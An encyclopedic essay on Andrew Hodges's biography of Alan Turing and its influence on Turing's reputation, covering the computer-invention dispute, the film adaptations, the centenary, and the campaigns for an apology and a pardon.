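# Andrew Hodges's influence on the public and scientific image of Alan Turing

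## Turing's reputation before 1983 and what the biography changed

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was a British mathematician and one of the founders of computing. In a 1936 paper he described a universal machine, an imaginary device that can carry out any computation once it has a description of the steps. During the Second World War he worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where he designed the Bombe, a machine that searched for the settings of the German Enigma cipher. After the war he drew up plans for an electronic computer, the ACE, at the National Physical Laboratory, and then moved to Manchester University. There he wrote "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), which proposed what later writers call the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through written conversation. In 1952 a court convicted him of gross indecency for a sexual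 relationship with a man. He underwent a year of hormone treatment instead of going to prison, and died of cyanide poisoning in June 1954, aged 41, almost certainly by suicide.

Andrew Hodges, the author of *Alan Turing: The Enigma* (1983), is a mathematician born in London in 1949. He was active in the gay liberation movement in the 1970s and completed a doctorate in 1975 on twistor theory, Roger Penrose's way of describing space and time with light rays as the basic objects. In laughmaths' *interview with andrew hodges part 1* (2012), he recalled first coming across Turing's name in 1969, when he was a Cambridge undergraduate reading about Turing machines outside the syllabus. In 1972–73 he was surprised to hear it again from older men in Gay Liberation who had known Turing personally. In the mid-1970s, books began to reveal what had happened at Bletchley Park. A BBC programme on Enigma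 mentioned that Turing had been there but didn't discuss his work, while Hodges's acquaintances told him that Turing had been the most important figure in the project. Hodges wrote the biography between 1977 and 1983, alongside his research. The release of wartime secrets is therefore both a rival explanation for Turing's later fame and one of the reasons Hodges wrote the book.

Turing was much better known in some groups than in others before the biography appeared in 1983, so its effect on his reputation varied too.

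### A name among logicians and programmers

Turing was not a public figure when he died. Hodges, writing for the 2012 centenary of Turing's birth, notes that the first British book on computers, published in 1953, ridiculed Turing machines as "incomprehensible". The Royal Society had elected Turing a Fellow in 1951 for his 1936 paper, but few people outside a small academic field valued the paper, and nobody could talk about his wartime work.

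The first book about Turing was *Alan M. Turing*, by his mother (Sara Turing, 1959). She compiled school reports, letters and the opinions of experts as material for "a future biographer". Official secrecy left what she called a regrettable gap of six years, but she made other omissions herself. In his foreword to the 2012 edition, the logician Martin Davis points out that she did not mention her son's homosexuality, his arrest, or his wartime engagement to Joan Clarke, a fellow codebreaker. She believed that the cyanide had got onto his apple by accident. The chapter on his broadcasts and intelligent machinery is about two pages long.

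American programmers had meanwhile found a use for Turing. In 1936 he set out to prove that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it follows from given assumptions. To do that, he needed to define a mechanical procedure exactly. He pictured a person calculating and reduced the activity to a few acts: reading a symbol, writing a symbol, moving along a paper tape, and looking up the next step in a table. A machine could follow such a table. Because the table is a row of symbols, a second machine, called the universal machine, could read it from its own tape and do whatever the first would have done.

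Twenty years later, each manufacturer's computer had its own code, and the idea helped programmers who wanted languages that would work on all of them. Andrew Booth, a British computer builder, credited Turing in a 1959 speech with "the fundamental theorem upon which all studies of automatic programming are based", namely that a computer with a certain minimum of instructions can simulate any other. Daylight (2023), in *True Turing*, quotes the speech and finds no sign that Booth, or the American programming specialist Alan Perlis, had read the 1936 paper in full. They knew it from explanations written in the early 1950s by former students of the logician Alonzo Church.

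Perlis, John Carr and Saul Gorn, who were influential members of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), wanted to connect programming with logic. *Why Did Computer Science Make a Hero Out of Turing?*, by Bullynck, Daylight and De Mol, uses Gorn's papers to trace the naming of the ACM's prize. In August 1965 the program committee, which included Anthony Oettinger, who had known Turing, proposed an annual lecture named after "Allen" M. Turing. A year later Lewis Clapp, who chaired the awards committee, argued that an award would improve the ACM's image as a professional society, and suggested naming it after John von Neumann or Turing. The first Turing Award went to Perlis in 1966. The three historians openly speculate that people associated von Neumann too closely with hardware, and that his Cold War politics may have put off the more liberal Carr, Gorn and Perlis. They write that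 Turing was "not well known in computing at large", which is consistent with the misspelling of his first name. Even so, the highest honour in computer science had carried his name for seventeen years when Hodges published his biography.

### Artificial intelligence before the biography

Turing's standing as a founder of artificial intelligence (AI) predates Hodges's biography, since AI researchers took up his 1950 paper almost at once. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) describes how Turing set aside the question "Can machines think?" as too meaningless to discuss, replaced it with the imitation game, answered nine objections to machine intelligence, and closed with a programme of research on machines that learn. New researchers could find in Turing's paper a goal and a defence against their critics.

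In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon defined the AI problem as getting a machine to behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human being. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) connects this definition to Turing's game. The connection is partly an inference, though Minsky described the test in very similar words in a 2013 interview. The evidence is more direct in *Automata Studies*, a collection McCarthy and Shannon published in 1956, where they refer to "the Turing definition of thinking".

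Other computer scientists drew on Turing's work over the next decade. In 1958 Carr, a president of the ACM, started from the universal machine instead of the imitation game. In a passage that Daylight quotes, he argued that a program can describe the actions of living beings, that digital computers have all the features of universal machines, and that they can therefore "duplicate human beings". In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum presented ELIZA, a program that kept up a conversation from prepared scripts, as a "striking form of Turing's test". Minsky's 1967 textbook referred readers to Turing's "brilliant" article for a satisfactory refutation of many objections to thinking machines. Gonçalves (2025), who quotes both Weizenbaum and Minsky in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, thinks Weizenbaum misread the test, but Weizenbaum plainly expected his readers to know whose test it was.

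Some of this reached non-scientists. In the late 1960s Minsky advised Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Clarke wrote in his text that the ship's computer, HAL, could easily pass the Turing test. Bowen observes in *The Impact of Alan Turing* that Christopher Evans's popular book *The Mighty Micro* (1979) has many index entries for Turing and the Turing test but none for the Turing machine. *The Mind's I*, a later anthology edited by Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett, reprinted Turing on the objections to thinking machines. The New York Review of Books counted the Turing test among the book's central theses about the mind. In January 1982 the home-computer magazine COMPUTE! (1982) explained the test step by step, including the use of two terminals. In the same month The Spectator (1982) introduced Turing as the man who first defined machine intelligence.

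Turing had a secure place in AI nearly thirty years before the biography, and some place in popular writing about computers. Popular writers connected his name with machine intelligence but knew little about his life. The Spectator's reviewer put his definition of machine intelligence in the 1930s, and in Clarke's text he settles the question of thinking machines in the 1940s.

### What Hodges put together

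By the early 1980s, different groups knew Turing for different parts of his work. In *The Turing person*, a review of the biography, the historian of mathematics Ivor Grattan-Guinness (1984) wrote that mathematicians and philosophers knew the Turing machine, some biologists knew an unfinished attempt to treat the growth of living forms mathematically, and students of the Second World War had recently learned of the codebreaking. His list omits AI, despite what Minsky and McCarthy had been writing since the 1950s, which suggests how little these groups overlapped.

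Hodges worked from archives and from the memories of people who had known Turing. His source for one detail of Turing's schooldays is a letter that a former teacher, Donald Eperson, sent him in January 1978, fifty years after the event. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) cites that letter as an example of his thoroughness, and still ranks the book as the most important source on Turing's life before and after the war. Its praise for his account of the war is more qualified, because Hodges had few documents and much has come out since, including the internal history of Hut 8, the Bletchley Park section that attacked the German naval Enigma.

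Hodges could also explain the mathematics. Ray Monk, the biographer of Wittgenstein, wrote in 1997 that Hodges had described the logic and the codebreaking in more depth than most biographers could, and had linked a scientist's work and life in a way that hardly anyone had tried before. Monk thought Hodges was almost perfectly matched to his subject, since both were mathematicians and both were gay. Hodges's website reproduces this tribute among many others, and an author's selection of praise will leave out the doubters. Monk's praise carries more weight than most because he acted on it. He read the book in 1983 and immediately wanted to write something similar about Wittgenstein.

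Hodges presents Turing's interest in machine intelligence as growing out of his work on computing. As the philosopher Stuart Hampshire retold it in the London Review of Books, Turing moved in 1943–44 from the abstract machine of 1936 to the idea of a real one, because he saw what fast electronic switching and new ways of storing information would allow. He then became increasingly preoccupied with the likeness between such a machine and the brain, through a debate at Manchester in October 1949 and into the 1950 paper. Hodges gives a brief version of the same account in *Alan Turing*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he says that Turing's motives were scientific rather than commercial and that his contention that a properly programmed computer could rival the brain founded the AI programme of later decades. A reader who came to the 1950 paper through this account would see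 it as the outcome of fifteen years' thought. In *My Publications*, on his website, Hodges also connects the paper to Turing's private life, calling its test "a sort of Turing Trial" that anticipated his 1952 trial.

Daylight disputes that interpretation. He reads Hodges's Turing as mainly a materialist, someone who holds that mind is a matter of physical mechanism, and argues that Turing was an idealist. He points out that the 1936 paper also mentions "choice machines", which stop and wait for an outside operator to decide, and that in 1948 Turing wanted machines to learn as a child does, through constant interference from their surroundings. On this reading, Turing never thought that a fixed program could capture a creative mind. Part of Daylight's evidence is a piece from about 1932 in which Turing wrote that spirit is "eternally connected with matter". Daylight cites it from Hodges's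 biography and continues to rely on Hodges for the facts.

### The first reviews, and a count of mentions

The biography appeared in Britain and the United States in October and November 1983. Hofstadter wrote in the New York Times Book Review that it was hard to imagine "a more thoughtful and warm biography", and I. J. Good, in *Nature*, called it "a first-class contribution to history". Hodges credits Hofstadter with doing much to draw attention to the book. Hofstadter had already reprinted Turing in *The Mind's I*, and Good, who appears in the biography, had worked with Turing during and after the war. Turing's existing reputation among AI writers and old colleagues helped the book get noticed.

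In a review that the London Review lists under 16 February 1984, Hampshire wrote that Turing was "not very well-known" before the book appeared, and that his genius was of a kind unlikely to spread abroad. The 1936 paper had preserved his name "at least for logicians". Yet Hampshire also called the 1950 article the "first milestone" in a debate about minds and machines that many writers had since joined. He admired the biography, with two reservations. He did not believe, on Hodges's own evidence, that exclusion from secret government work had been so great a blow to Turing. He also thought it impossible to tell whether the emphasis on homosexuality, with a quotation from Walt Whitman at the head of every chapter, was true to Turing's own experience.

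A month earlier, on 19 January 1984, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books had called Turing's part in shaping modern thought "half-forgotten". The reviewer had dealt with Turing in the 1930s and 1940s and remembered that nobody in that circle doubted he was a genius. Someone with those memories would naturally speak of forgetting, but most readers in 1984 had never heard of Turing. The reviewer was definite that, until Hodges published his inquiries, it had been an enigma how such a distinguished life ended in a wreck.

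Reviewers' impressions are a loose measure of Turing's reputation, but there is one attempt at a count. Bowen, a computer scientist, used Google's Ngram Viewer to plot how often "Alan Turing" occurs in digitised books from 1960 to 2005. Mentions rise steadily from the late 1970s, with a very marked peak in 1983.

The peak is weak evidence of the biography's effect on other authors, because the book came out in the last three months of 1983 and left them almost no time to read it, respond and get into print before January. The biography itself could account for much of the spike, since it is a 587-page book about Turing with his full name in the title, and Bowen does not report a count without it. The earlier rise came before the book, so Hodges cannot have caused it. Bowen links that rise to the disclosures about Bletchley Park, and the boom in books on computers must have contributed too.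 The phrase he searched for also misses "Turing machine" and "Turing test" where they appear without the first name, which is how scientists had mostly used Turing's name. The graph is decent evidence that interest was growing before 1983. Showing what the book added would require comparing the slope before and after that year, with the biography and its reprints excluded.

Bullynck, Daylight and De Mol divide Turing's posthumous recognition into two waves. The first, which included the Turing Award of 1966, was "but a ripple" beside the second. The second began with the disclosure of his war work in the 1970s, continued with the biography, which added the life of a gay man in a homophobic world, and culminated in the centenary. They therefore place Hodges in the middle of a movement already under way. Colin Clews, in Gay in the 80s' *1983. Book* (2014), claims that Hodges began the process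 and largely drove it. This overstates his role in making Turing's name known, since computer scientists and historians of the war were already doing so, but it holds up better for the story of Turing's life. The host of a 2016 lecture at the University of Oxford made roughly this distinction when he said of the Turing story that without Hodges "we wouldn't have it in the form that we have it today".

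The public was slow to take up the story. Bowen calls the biography a turning point but adds that "even then, the tide did not turn very rapidly"; he gives much of the credit for Turing's wider fame to the centenary, the royal pardon of 2013 and works for stage and screen. Daylight also describes Turing's name as gaining popularity only gradually through the last quarter of the twentieth century, if not later. For example, the home-computer magazine COMPUTE! explained the Turing test as a procedure in 1982 and gave only Turing's surname. By May 1986, two and a half years after the biography came out, the magazine was recommending it as a portrait of "a major thinker's life and ideas".

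## Turing as founder of computing and AI in later histories

Many people know Turing's story from a shorter history, an encyclopedia, a play or a film, and have never read Hodges's biography. The biography's influence therefore depends a good deal on what the people who made those works took from it.

### What later writers and film-makers took

Writers on Turing's life have relied on the biography since it was published. Jim Holt, in the New Yorker in 2006, called it "an essential resource for all subsequent accounts of Turing's life". Martin Davis wrote in *The Universal Computer* (2000), a history of the logic behind computers, that he had been fortunate to have the biography available. Hodges reprints both remarks on his website.

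Novelists also used Hodges's biography. In *What Was Alan Turing Really Like?*, Rucker (2010) describes marking and copying out passages from it for a novel about Turing. Most concern Turing's habits and talk: the teddy bear he sat in front of a book, the trousers he held up with string, and the silver bars he buried in case of invasion and could never find again. Such borrowing is easy to trace because Hodges got so much of his material from private papers and people who had known Turing.

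Davis had worked on Turing's mathematics for decades and needed Hodges's biography mainly for the facts of Turing's life. He thanked Hodges, but that isn't evidence that he got the main thesis of *The Universal Computer* from him, which is that Turing's universal machine was the crucial step towards the modern computer.

Hodges also wrote some of the short accounts that people consult first. He wrote the Turing entry for the Dictionary of National Biography in 1995 and put an extended version on his website, and the makers of another film about Turing reprinted his text on their own site. In this short biography, Hodges says that Turing now appears, "in four inadequate words", as the founder of computer science, and adds that nobody spoke those words in Turing's lifetime. Further on, he makes the stronger claim that Turing "in effect, invented the digital computer" by planning an electronic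 universal machine at the end of the war.

Hugh Whitemore's play *Breaking the Code* brought Turing's story to the stage in 1986 and later became a television film. Whitemore kept the codebreaking and the arrest but changed some names. Turing's fiancée, Joan Clarke, became Pat Green. Arnold Murray, the young man in the 1952 case, became Ron Miller, the name Turing had given to a character in an unfinished short story. Whitemore probably found the name in the biography, where Hodges quotes from the story.

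*The Imitation Game* (2014) changed much more. The biography inspired the film, according to the University of Oxford's notes to Hodges's *Strachey Lecture*, but the script credits Turing with nearly everything done at Bletchley Park. CASTAC's *How influential was Alan Turing?* (2015), an essay on a blog run by anthropologists of science and computing, points to a scene in which his colleagues puzzle over the cipher on paper while Turing builds the Bombe alone in another room with a screwdriver. Copeland and Proudfoot explain in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer* that Turing worked out the logical design in late 1939 and handed it to Harold Keen, an engineer at the British Tabulating Machine Company in Letchworth. An improved model that Bletchley Park installed in the summer of 1940 included an ingenious addition by Gordon Welchman.

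The film's portrayal of Turing as a lone builder did not come from Hodges. His short biography mentions Welchman's contribution and the "vital ideas and information" that Polish mathematicians gave the British in July 1939. It does describe Turing as "happy to work alone on a problem that defeated others", and the film-makers may have started from a description like this.

*The Imitation Game* ends with text saying that Turing's machine led to research on "Turing Machines", which we now call computers. This confuses the Bombe with the universal machine of 1936, while Hodges distinguishes the two.

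The film reached people the book had not. *Forging patterns and making waves from biology to geology* (2015), a commentary on Turing's work in biology, says he was largely unknown to the general public only a decade earlier, despite "an excellent biography". It credits television dramas, stories about Bletchley Park and then the film with changing that. This is one scientist's impression, but it agrees with Bowen's view that public interest grew slowly. If it is right, the biography had its largest effect on the public indirectly, through people who altered what Hodges had written.

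### The centenary

The centenary made Turing far more famous two years before the film. Events in 21 countries included conferences at Princeton, Cambridge and Manchester, a concert in Seattle and an opera in Finland. The ACM brought together 33 winners of the Turing Award. Publishers issued or reissued dozens of books with Turing's name in the title.

Hodges's 1983 biography of Turing was reissued in 2012 with a new preface. James Sumner, a historian of science, reviewed it in "Turing Today" (2012), and in a passage that Hodges reprints, he wrote that Hodges "stands out as both agent and chronicler" in the re-evaluation of Turing. The biography closes with an author's note that surveys Turing's reputation up to 1983, and Sumner saw the new preface as mainly an attempt to take in "the scope and consequences of his own success". Sumner thought that Hodges's insistence in 1983 that Turing was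 "a figure in world history" might have sounded grandiose at the time but had since become the mainstream view.

Hodges helped shape Turing's reputation as well as recording it, so he had an obvious stake in the story. Yet in October 2012 he explained the centenary's success without mentioning his book. He pointed to two changes since the 1990s. Attitudes to homosexuality had shifted so far that young people could scarcely believe what the law had been in 1952, and computers had turned from remote installations into something people used every day to talk to each other. Both explanations are plausible, and these changes, which Hodges did not cause, may also explain why a story he had told in full in 1983 found its largest audience nearly thirty years later.

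Some computer scientists thought the celebrations had gone too far. Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, warned soon afterwards of a slide "from celebration to hagiography". He wrote that the speakers could leave listeners believing that Turing had created computing single-handed. Vardi pointed out that Alonzo Church and his students at Princeton had formalised computability in the early 1930s, and that Emil Post independently arrived at a machine equivalent to Turing's. He added that Turing built on Polish and British work at Bletchley Park, where 12,000 people took part in the codebreaking. Vardi still gave Turing a large share of the credit. Kurt Gödel had found Church's account of computability "thoroughly unsatisfactory", and Turing's analysis of what a machine can do settled the matter.

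The habit continued after the centenary. In *Paying Tribute to Alan Turing's Life and Work* (SIAM News, 2017), Ernest Davis reviewed *The Turing Guide*, a collection of 42 essays of which the philosopher Jack Copeland wrote or co-wrote 13. Davis admired the book but found it at times "worshipful", and he thought it unfair that an extended history of the Turing machine left out Post.

### Whether Turing invented the computer

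The historian of computing Thomas Haigh makes the most detailed objection in *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer* (2014). He treats the founding of computer science and the invention of the computer as separate questions.

On the first, he points out that computer science did not exist in the early 1950s. It had no departments, journals or textbooks. People who worked with computers held posts in mathematics, physics or engineering, and had to justify their work by its use to those fields. Some of them wanted their own discipline, and to win respect in research universities they needed a body of theory that didn't already belong to engineers or applied mathematicians. During the 1950s they found an important part of it in Turing's 1936 paper, which made him a founder of the discipline in retrospect. Turing did little to promote this use of the paper. He founded no journal, had no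 part in the ACM, and had largely moved on to other subjects by the time he died.

Haigh traces the computers of the late 1940s to the "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC" rather than to Turing's paper. The "First Draft", which circulated in 1945 under John von Neumann's name, described a planned American computer. It explained how to store a program and its data together in a large, fast electronic memory with numbered locations, and how to write each instruction as an operation followed by an address. Turing's paper contains no addresses and no instructions of that form. Turing also never describes the universal machine altering its own instructions, though people often credit him with the idea.

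Haigh then argues that the First Draft would have been the same if Turing had never written his paper, except possibly for the circuit notation, which von Neumann borrowed from authors who had cited Turing. Turing wrote his own design, the ACE, after reading the First Draft.

Other historians have reached similar conclusions about the builders of the early machines. Daylight's *Towards a Historical Notion of 'Turing—the Father of Computer Science'* (2015) argues that Howard Aiken, Presper Eckert and John Mauchly in the United States and Konrad Zuse in Germany did not depend on the universal machine. In the abstract of his earlier manuscript, Daylight went further and said that they were not even aware of it. Herbert Bruderer, a historian of technology writing for Communications of the ACM, agrees that they didn't know of Turing's ideas, "at least in the beginning", and thinks that Turing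 contributed little or nothing to the design of any British stored-program machine except the ACE. Daylight is more cautious than Haigh about the First Draft, saying only that it is unclear whether Turing's work influenced it in any identifiable way.

Copeland and his fellow philosopher Diane Proudfoot think that Turing's 1936 paper influenced the development of the computer through von Neumann, who came to know Turing at Princeton between 1936 and 1938. Their strongest evidence comes from Stanley Frankel, a physicist at Los Alamos, who recalled that von Neumann introduced him to the paper in about 1943 or 1944 and urged him to study it. Von Neumann "firmly emphasized" that the fundamental conception was Turing's, apart from whatever Charles Babbage and Ada Lovelace had anticipated. Frankel thought that von Neumann might be called the computer's midwife but would never have called himself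 its father. Julian Bigelow, von Neumann's chief engineer on a later computer at Princeton, said that von Neumann understood the stored program more deeply than anyone else, partly because he knew Turing's logic. Copeland and Proudfoot also quote von Neumann's 1946 letter to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, which mentions "the great positive contribution of Turing".

This is good evidence that von Neumann knew the paper before he wrote the First Draft and thought highly of it. Haigh accepts that he knew it, but complains that Copeland often relies on what people said many years later. Frankel's account is one such recollection. Von Neumann's letter to Wiener is much closer in time, but he wrote it the year after the First Draft. None of this evidence identifies a feature of the EDVAC design that von Neumann could not have thought of without Turing.

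The two sides also mean different things by the invention. Copeland and Proudfoot mean the principle of the universal machine, with coded instructions in its memory. Haigh means the arrangement of memory, addresses and instructions that engineers could build. He adds that Babbage thought of a single machine doing different jobs long before Turing did. Haigh has the stronger case on the engineering, but Copeland and Proudfoot have a good case that Turing helped von Neumann see how much such a machine could do.

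Hodges, by contrast, writes in his short biography that Turing reached the idea of the computer independently during the war, and that the EDVAC report then pre-empted him. This account depends little on what von Neumann had read. One weakness is that Turing wrote the ACE design only after reading the EDVAC report, so it is hard to tell from the design what he would have produced without the report.

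By 2012 Hodges was basing Turing's importance on later developments in computing. In his centenary article he wrote that the universal machine had "really been vindicated" only recently, as general-purpose chips took over more functions. He conceded that nobody had really followed up Turing's plans for what is now called software, and he regretted that Turing had not published more of his ideas. Haigh could agree with most of this, because Turing's paper can be an excellent description of what computers have become even if the engineers of the 1940s worked from other plans.

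### How far the critics blame Hodges

Critics of Turing's image as the founder of computing mostly blame people other than Hodges. Haigh criticizes newspaper articles, online discussions and scholars such as Copeland and Martin Davis. One of his examples is the common belief that Turing designed Colossus, the electronic codebreaking machine that Tommy Flowers and his team built. Haigh recommends Hodges's book as "the monumental biography that originally put Turing on the road to broader fame". Vardi criticized speakers at the centenary, and the CASTAC essay criticized screenwriters.

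Hodges also seems to have had little effect on professional historians of computers. Haigh notes that the two main overview histories of the 1990s barely mention Turing, though both came out more than ten years after the biography. Simon Lavington, a historian of early British computers, still gave a measured answer when The Open University asked him about Turing's place, saying that Turing was one of the fathers of computing and that "some people would say the uncle".

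However, the objection partly applies to Hodges too. The phrase "in effect, invented the digital computer" is very close to the claim that Haigh set out to refute. It appears in a text that Hodges offers as a summary of the biography, and more people will read the summary than the book.

The dispute over AI is milder. Vardi denies that Turing was the first to think about it, and quotes the philosopher Charles Peirce, who asked in 1887 how much of "the business of thinking" a machine could perform. But he calls Turing's 1950 paper the first deep philosophical investigation of the question. He also judges the Turing test "rather under-influential" in the history of AI. This seems hard to reconcile with the number of early AI researchers who appealed to the test, but it may be fair if he means that few of them organised their research around passing it.

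Hodges credits Turing with founding the AI programme, a view AI researchers held long before Hodges wrote about him. Daylight favours separating Turing's "machine intelligence" in Britain from the better-known "artificial intelligence" in the United States, which makes it harder to trace AI directly back to Turing.

The criticisms of the biography itself are narrower. Besides the thin documents on the war and Daylight's doubts about Turing's materialism, they include a disagreement about the Turing test. In a review of *The Legacy of Alan Turing, Volumes 1 and 2*, a pair of essay collections from 1996, Copeland faults Hodges for treating the test as an operational definition of intelligence. Such a definition equates intelligence with passing the test, so a machine that failed could not be intelligent. Turing had allowed in 1950 that a machine might think very differently from a person and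 so do badly on the test. The disagreement affects how people read the 1950 paper, but not whether Turing founded computing or AI.

### "Pryce's Buoy" and the lonely genius

The most recent challenge concerns Turing's character. In July 2026 Sarah Dillon, a professor of English at Cambridge, published a study of "Pryce's Buoy", a six-page handwritten fragment of a short story by Turing. According to the University of Cambridge's *Alan Turing's story*, Alec Pryce is a scientist famous for something he invented in his twenties. He has been working hard and doing his Christmas shopping, and goes looking for a young man. He finds Ron Miller, who is out of work and short of money. Turing moves between the two men's thoughts as they size each other up on a park bench. The manuscript breaks off mid-sentence after they reach a restaurant.

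Dillon is certain that Alec is Turing and that the story fictionalises the encounter in late 1951 that led to his arrest. She believes he wrote it in late 1952 or early 1953. Her main discovery is that he modelled it on part of *Hemlock and After*, a novel with gay characters that Angus Wilson published in July 1952. Turing followed Wilson's order of events, reused some of his phrasing and copied his way of shifting between points of view. Dillon argues that the public has come to accept a "two-dimensional stereotype" of Turing as isolated, socially unaware and interested only in logic and numbers. In the story she finds a playful, funny and literary man who liked sex.

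Hodges had quoted the fragment in 1983 as evidence about Turing's own life. In one of the passages that Rucker copied out, Alec shops for presents by walking round until something takes his fancy, then thinking of a friend it would please. Turing's narrator calls this an allegory of Alec's method of work, "which depended on waiting for inspiration". This fits a pattern that Hodges saw in Turing's career, in which inspiration came roughly every five years, from the Turing machine in 1935 to the theory of biological growth in 1950.

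The autobiographical reading is old, and King's College, Cambridge, which keeps the manuscript, described the story as "near-autobiographical" in an exhibition. Dillon adds the first full transcription and identifies events and wording that Turing took from a novel by Wilson. This borrowing makes the fragment a less reliable record of what happened in Manchester, but it is still good evidence of Turing's humour and of how he was prepared to write about himself after his conviction.

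Dillon's stereotype resembles the film much more than the biography. Rucker came away from Hodges's book delighted by an "odd-ball rebellious proto-hacker" who teased officials and made rude jokes. Still, some of the material for the stereotype is in Hodges. His short biography calls Turing "awkward of manner" and describes his story as one of "an isolated and autonomous mind". It also says that Turing relaxed at Cambridge by rowing and running rather than in the literary circles of King's College. Dillon's findings complicate that last point, at least for Turing's final years, because they show him reading a new novel, Wilson's *Hemlock and After*, closely enough to imitate it. Hodges knew that Turing had read the novel eagerly, and Wilson, who had known Turing, supplied the commendation on the cover of the first British edition of the biography.

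## The biography, the 2009 apology and the 2013 pardon

On 10 September 2009 the Prime Minister, Gordon Brown, apologised for the way Britain had treated Turing, and on 24 December 2013 the Queen pardoned him. Each decision followed a petition, but different people started the two petitions, and the man who started the first opposed the second. The evidence that Hodges's biography inspired either campaign is mostly indirect, though it is natural to credit him with both results because his book described Turing's trial in full, which Sara Turing's had not. Hodges himself disliked the wording of the first petition and objected to the pardon.

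### The petition for an apology

John Graham-Cumming, a British programmer, called for an apology on 23 June 2009, which would have been Turing's 97th birthday. He had been writing *The Geek Atlas*, a guidebook to places connected with science, and had always meant to include Turing. His blog post, *Alan Turing deserves an apology from the British Government* (2009), doesn't mention Hodges. It cites two sources: the inscription on the Turing memorial in Manchester ("Father of computer science, mathematician, logician, wartime codebreaker, victim of prejudice") and Wikipedia, for the fact that part of Manchester's ring road is called Alan Turing Way, which Graham-Cumming thought a feeble tribute.

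The biography may still have influenced him through Manchester. Graham Stringer, a former leader of the city council, named the road and supported the fund for the statue. In a Commons debate of June 2012, reprinted by the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament (2012), Stringer said he had never heard of Turing until he came across the name in a popular book mostly about the mathematicians Gödel and Hilbert. He looked Turing up and found the story "so devastating" that he told it in almost every speech he made against discrimination. Stringer did not say where he looked, but he was then campaigning against clause 28, the measure of the late 1980s that stopped councils from "promoting" homosexuality. Hodges's biography was by that time the obvious published source for Turing's arrest, so it is reasonable to guess that Stringer's story came from it, directly or at second hand.

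Graham-Cumming's petition, as Physics World quoted it, asked the government to recognise that Turing's work had "created much of the world we live in and saved us from Nazi Germany". Robertson's *Sorry, Turing* gives the final count as 31,612 signatures. The novelist Ian McEwan, the biologist Richard Dawkins and the gay rights campaigner Peter Tatchell signed it. A separate petition for people outside Britain gathered over 10,000 names. *Apologies to Turing*, a piece on Evolving Thoughts by one of those signatories, recommended Hodges's biography as the best history of the subject.

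### What Brown apologised for

Brown's statement, which the logician Richard Zach reprinted in full, is mainly about the war. Brown began with that year's anniversaries of D-Day and the outbreak of war, called Turing "most famous for his work on breaking the German Enigma codes", and ended with the defeat of fascism. He thanked "computer scientists" for their part in the campaign for an apology but didn't mention Turing's own contributions to computer science.

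In *Britain apologizes for treatment of Alan Turing* (2009), the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber praised the apology but observed that Brown and the people discussing the petition had emphasised the codebreaking and "less mentioned" Turing's contributions to computer science, in which he included artificial intelligence. On his blog, The Laboratorium (2009), the legal scholar James Grimmelmann asked whether the words "Turing machine" or "Turing test" rang a bell. The petition had asked for recognition of both kinds of work, so the narrower emphasis was Brown's. It suited his argument that Britain's debt to Turing made the treatment "all the more horrifying", because the war work was the easiest part of that debt to explain.

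Brown mentioned the "many thousands of other gay men" convicted under the same laws and the millions who had lived in fear of conviction, but his closing apology addressed only Turing. Tatchell told the New Statesman (2009) that the government should also apologise to the other men, whose number he estimated at 100,000.

Hodges took a similar view of the petition. In Laugh Maths' *Interview with Andrew Hodges. Part 3* (2012), he said its wording had been "too specific to Turing". He warmed to the campaign after reading Brown's statement, which he thought was very good. In his view, Brown had brought out the wider points and linked them much as the biography had, but he did not claim that anyone in Downing Street had used his book. By 2009 the same combination of war service and persecution had been on stage and television for two decades.

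### The pardon petition and the government's refusal

William Jones, of Manchester, submitted the second petition in November 2011, the same month that Channel 4 broadcast a documentary about Turing. It drew more than 20,000 signatures in two months and had 37,405 when it closed a year later, according to UK Parliament's *Grant a pardon to Alan Turing*. Jones wrote of the nation Turing had "done so much to save" and did not mention computing. He also hoped that a pardon might act as an apology to less famous men.

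Graham-Cumming thought this was a mistake. In The Register's *New Turing petition calls for criminal pardon* (2011), he argued that the government should pardon all the convicted men or none, and that pardoning only Turing would do nothing for men still living with a criminal record.

Lord McNally, a justice minister, refused the pardon in February 2012 on the grounds that Turing had been "properly convicted" of what was then an offence and would have known that he was breaking the law. Long-standing policy was to accept that such convictions had taken place and not try "to put right what cannot be put right". The blogger telescoper (2012) replied in *Why not pardon Turing?* that a pardon is an act of clemency, not a means of overturning wrongful convictions, so it did not matter whether the conviction was sound. Parliament had also pardoned soldiers executed for cowardice in the First World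 War, though their conduct had been an offence at the time.

Crispin Blunt, another justice minister, gave a fuller defence in the Commons debate of June 2012. He said ministers recommended a royal pardon only for someone both technically and morally innocent, and Turing was guilty under the law at the time. If they made an exception for him, tens of thousands of others could ask for the same, including about 16,000 living men. Old records often could not show whether the other person had consented or been of age. Blunt added that the 2006 Act that pardoned the soldiers had expressly left their convictions and sentences in place.

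Iain Stewart, the MP whose constituency included Bletchley Park, answered the worry about precedent by saying that Parliament could surely devise a law to clear Turing's name "and his only". Such a law would have spared officials many applications, but it would have deliberately singled Turing out, which was the unfairness that troubled Graham-Cumming.

Blunt began his speech by thanking Hodges for "helping my officials and me to get it right". This is the clearest documented link between Hodges and the official side of either campaign, and Hodges was helping a department that was refusing the pardon. Blunt was referring to the facts of Turing's life, and nothing in his thanks suggests that Hodges advised him on the decision.

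### The bill in the House of Lords

The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 allowed living men convicted of consensual sex with another man over 16 to apply for a "disregard", which removes the practical effects of the conviction, so that they need not disclose it to an employer. Lord Sharkey, a Liberal Democrat, tried to extend this to an estimated 49,000 men who had died. When the government refused, he took up the pardon for Turing as "a symbolic first step" towards helping the rest. He introduced a bill in July 2012 and brought it back in the next session.

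Support for a pardon grew in the meantime. In December 2012 Stephen Hawking, several peers and the president of the Royal Society wrote to the Daily Telegraph asking for one. In *Brushing off moral case for pardon of Alan Turing*, the barrister Alex Bailin and the solicitor John Halford warned that ministers might face a legal case if they went on dismissing the moral one.

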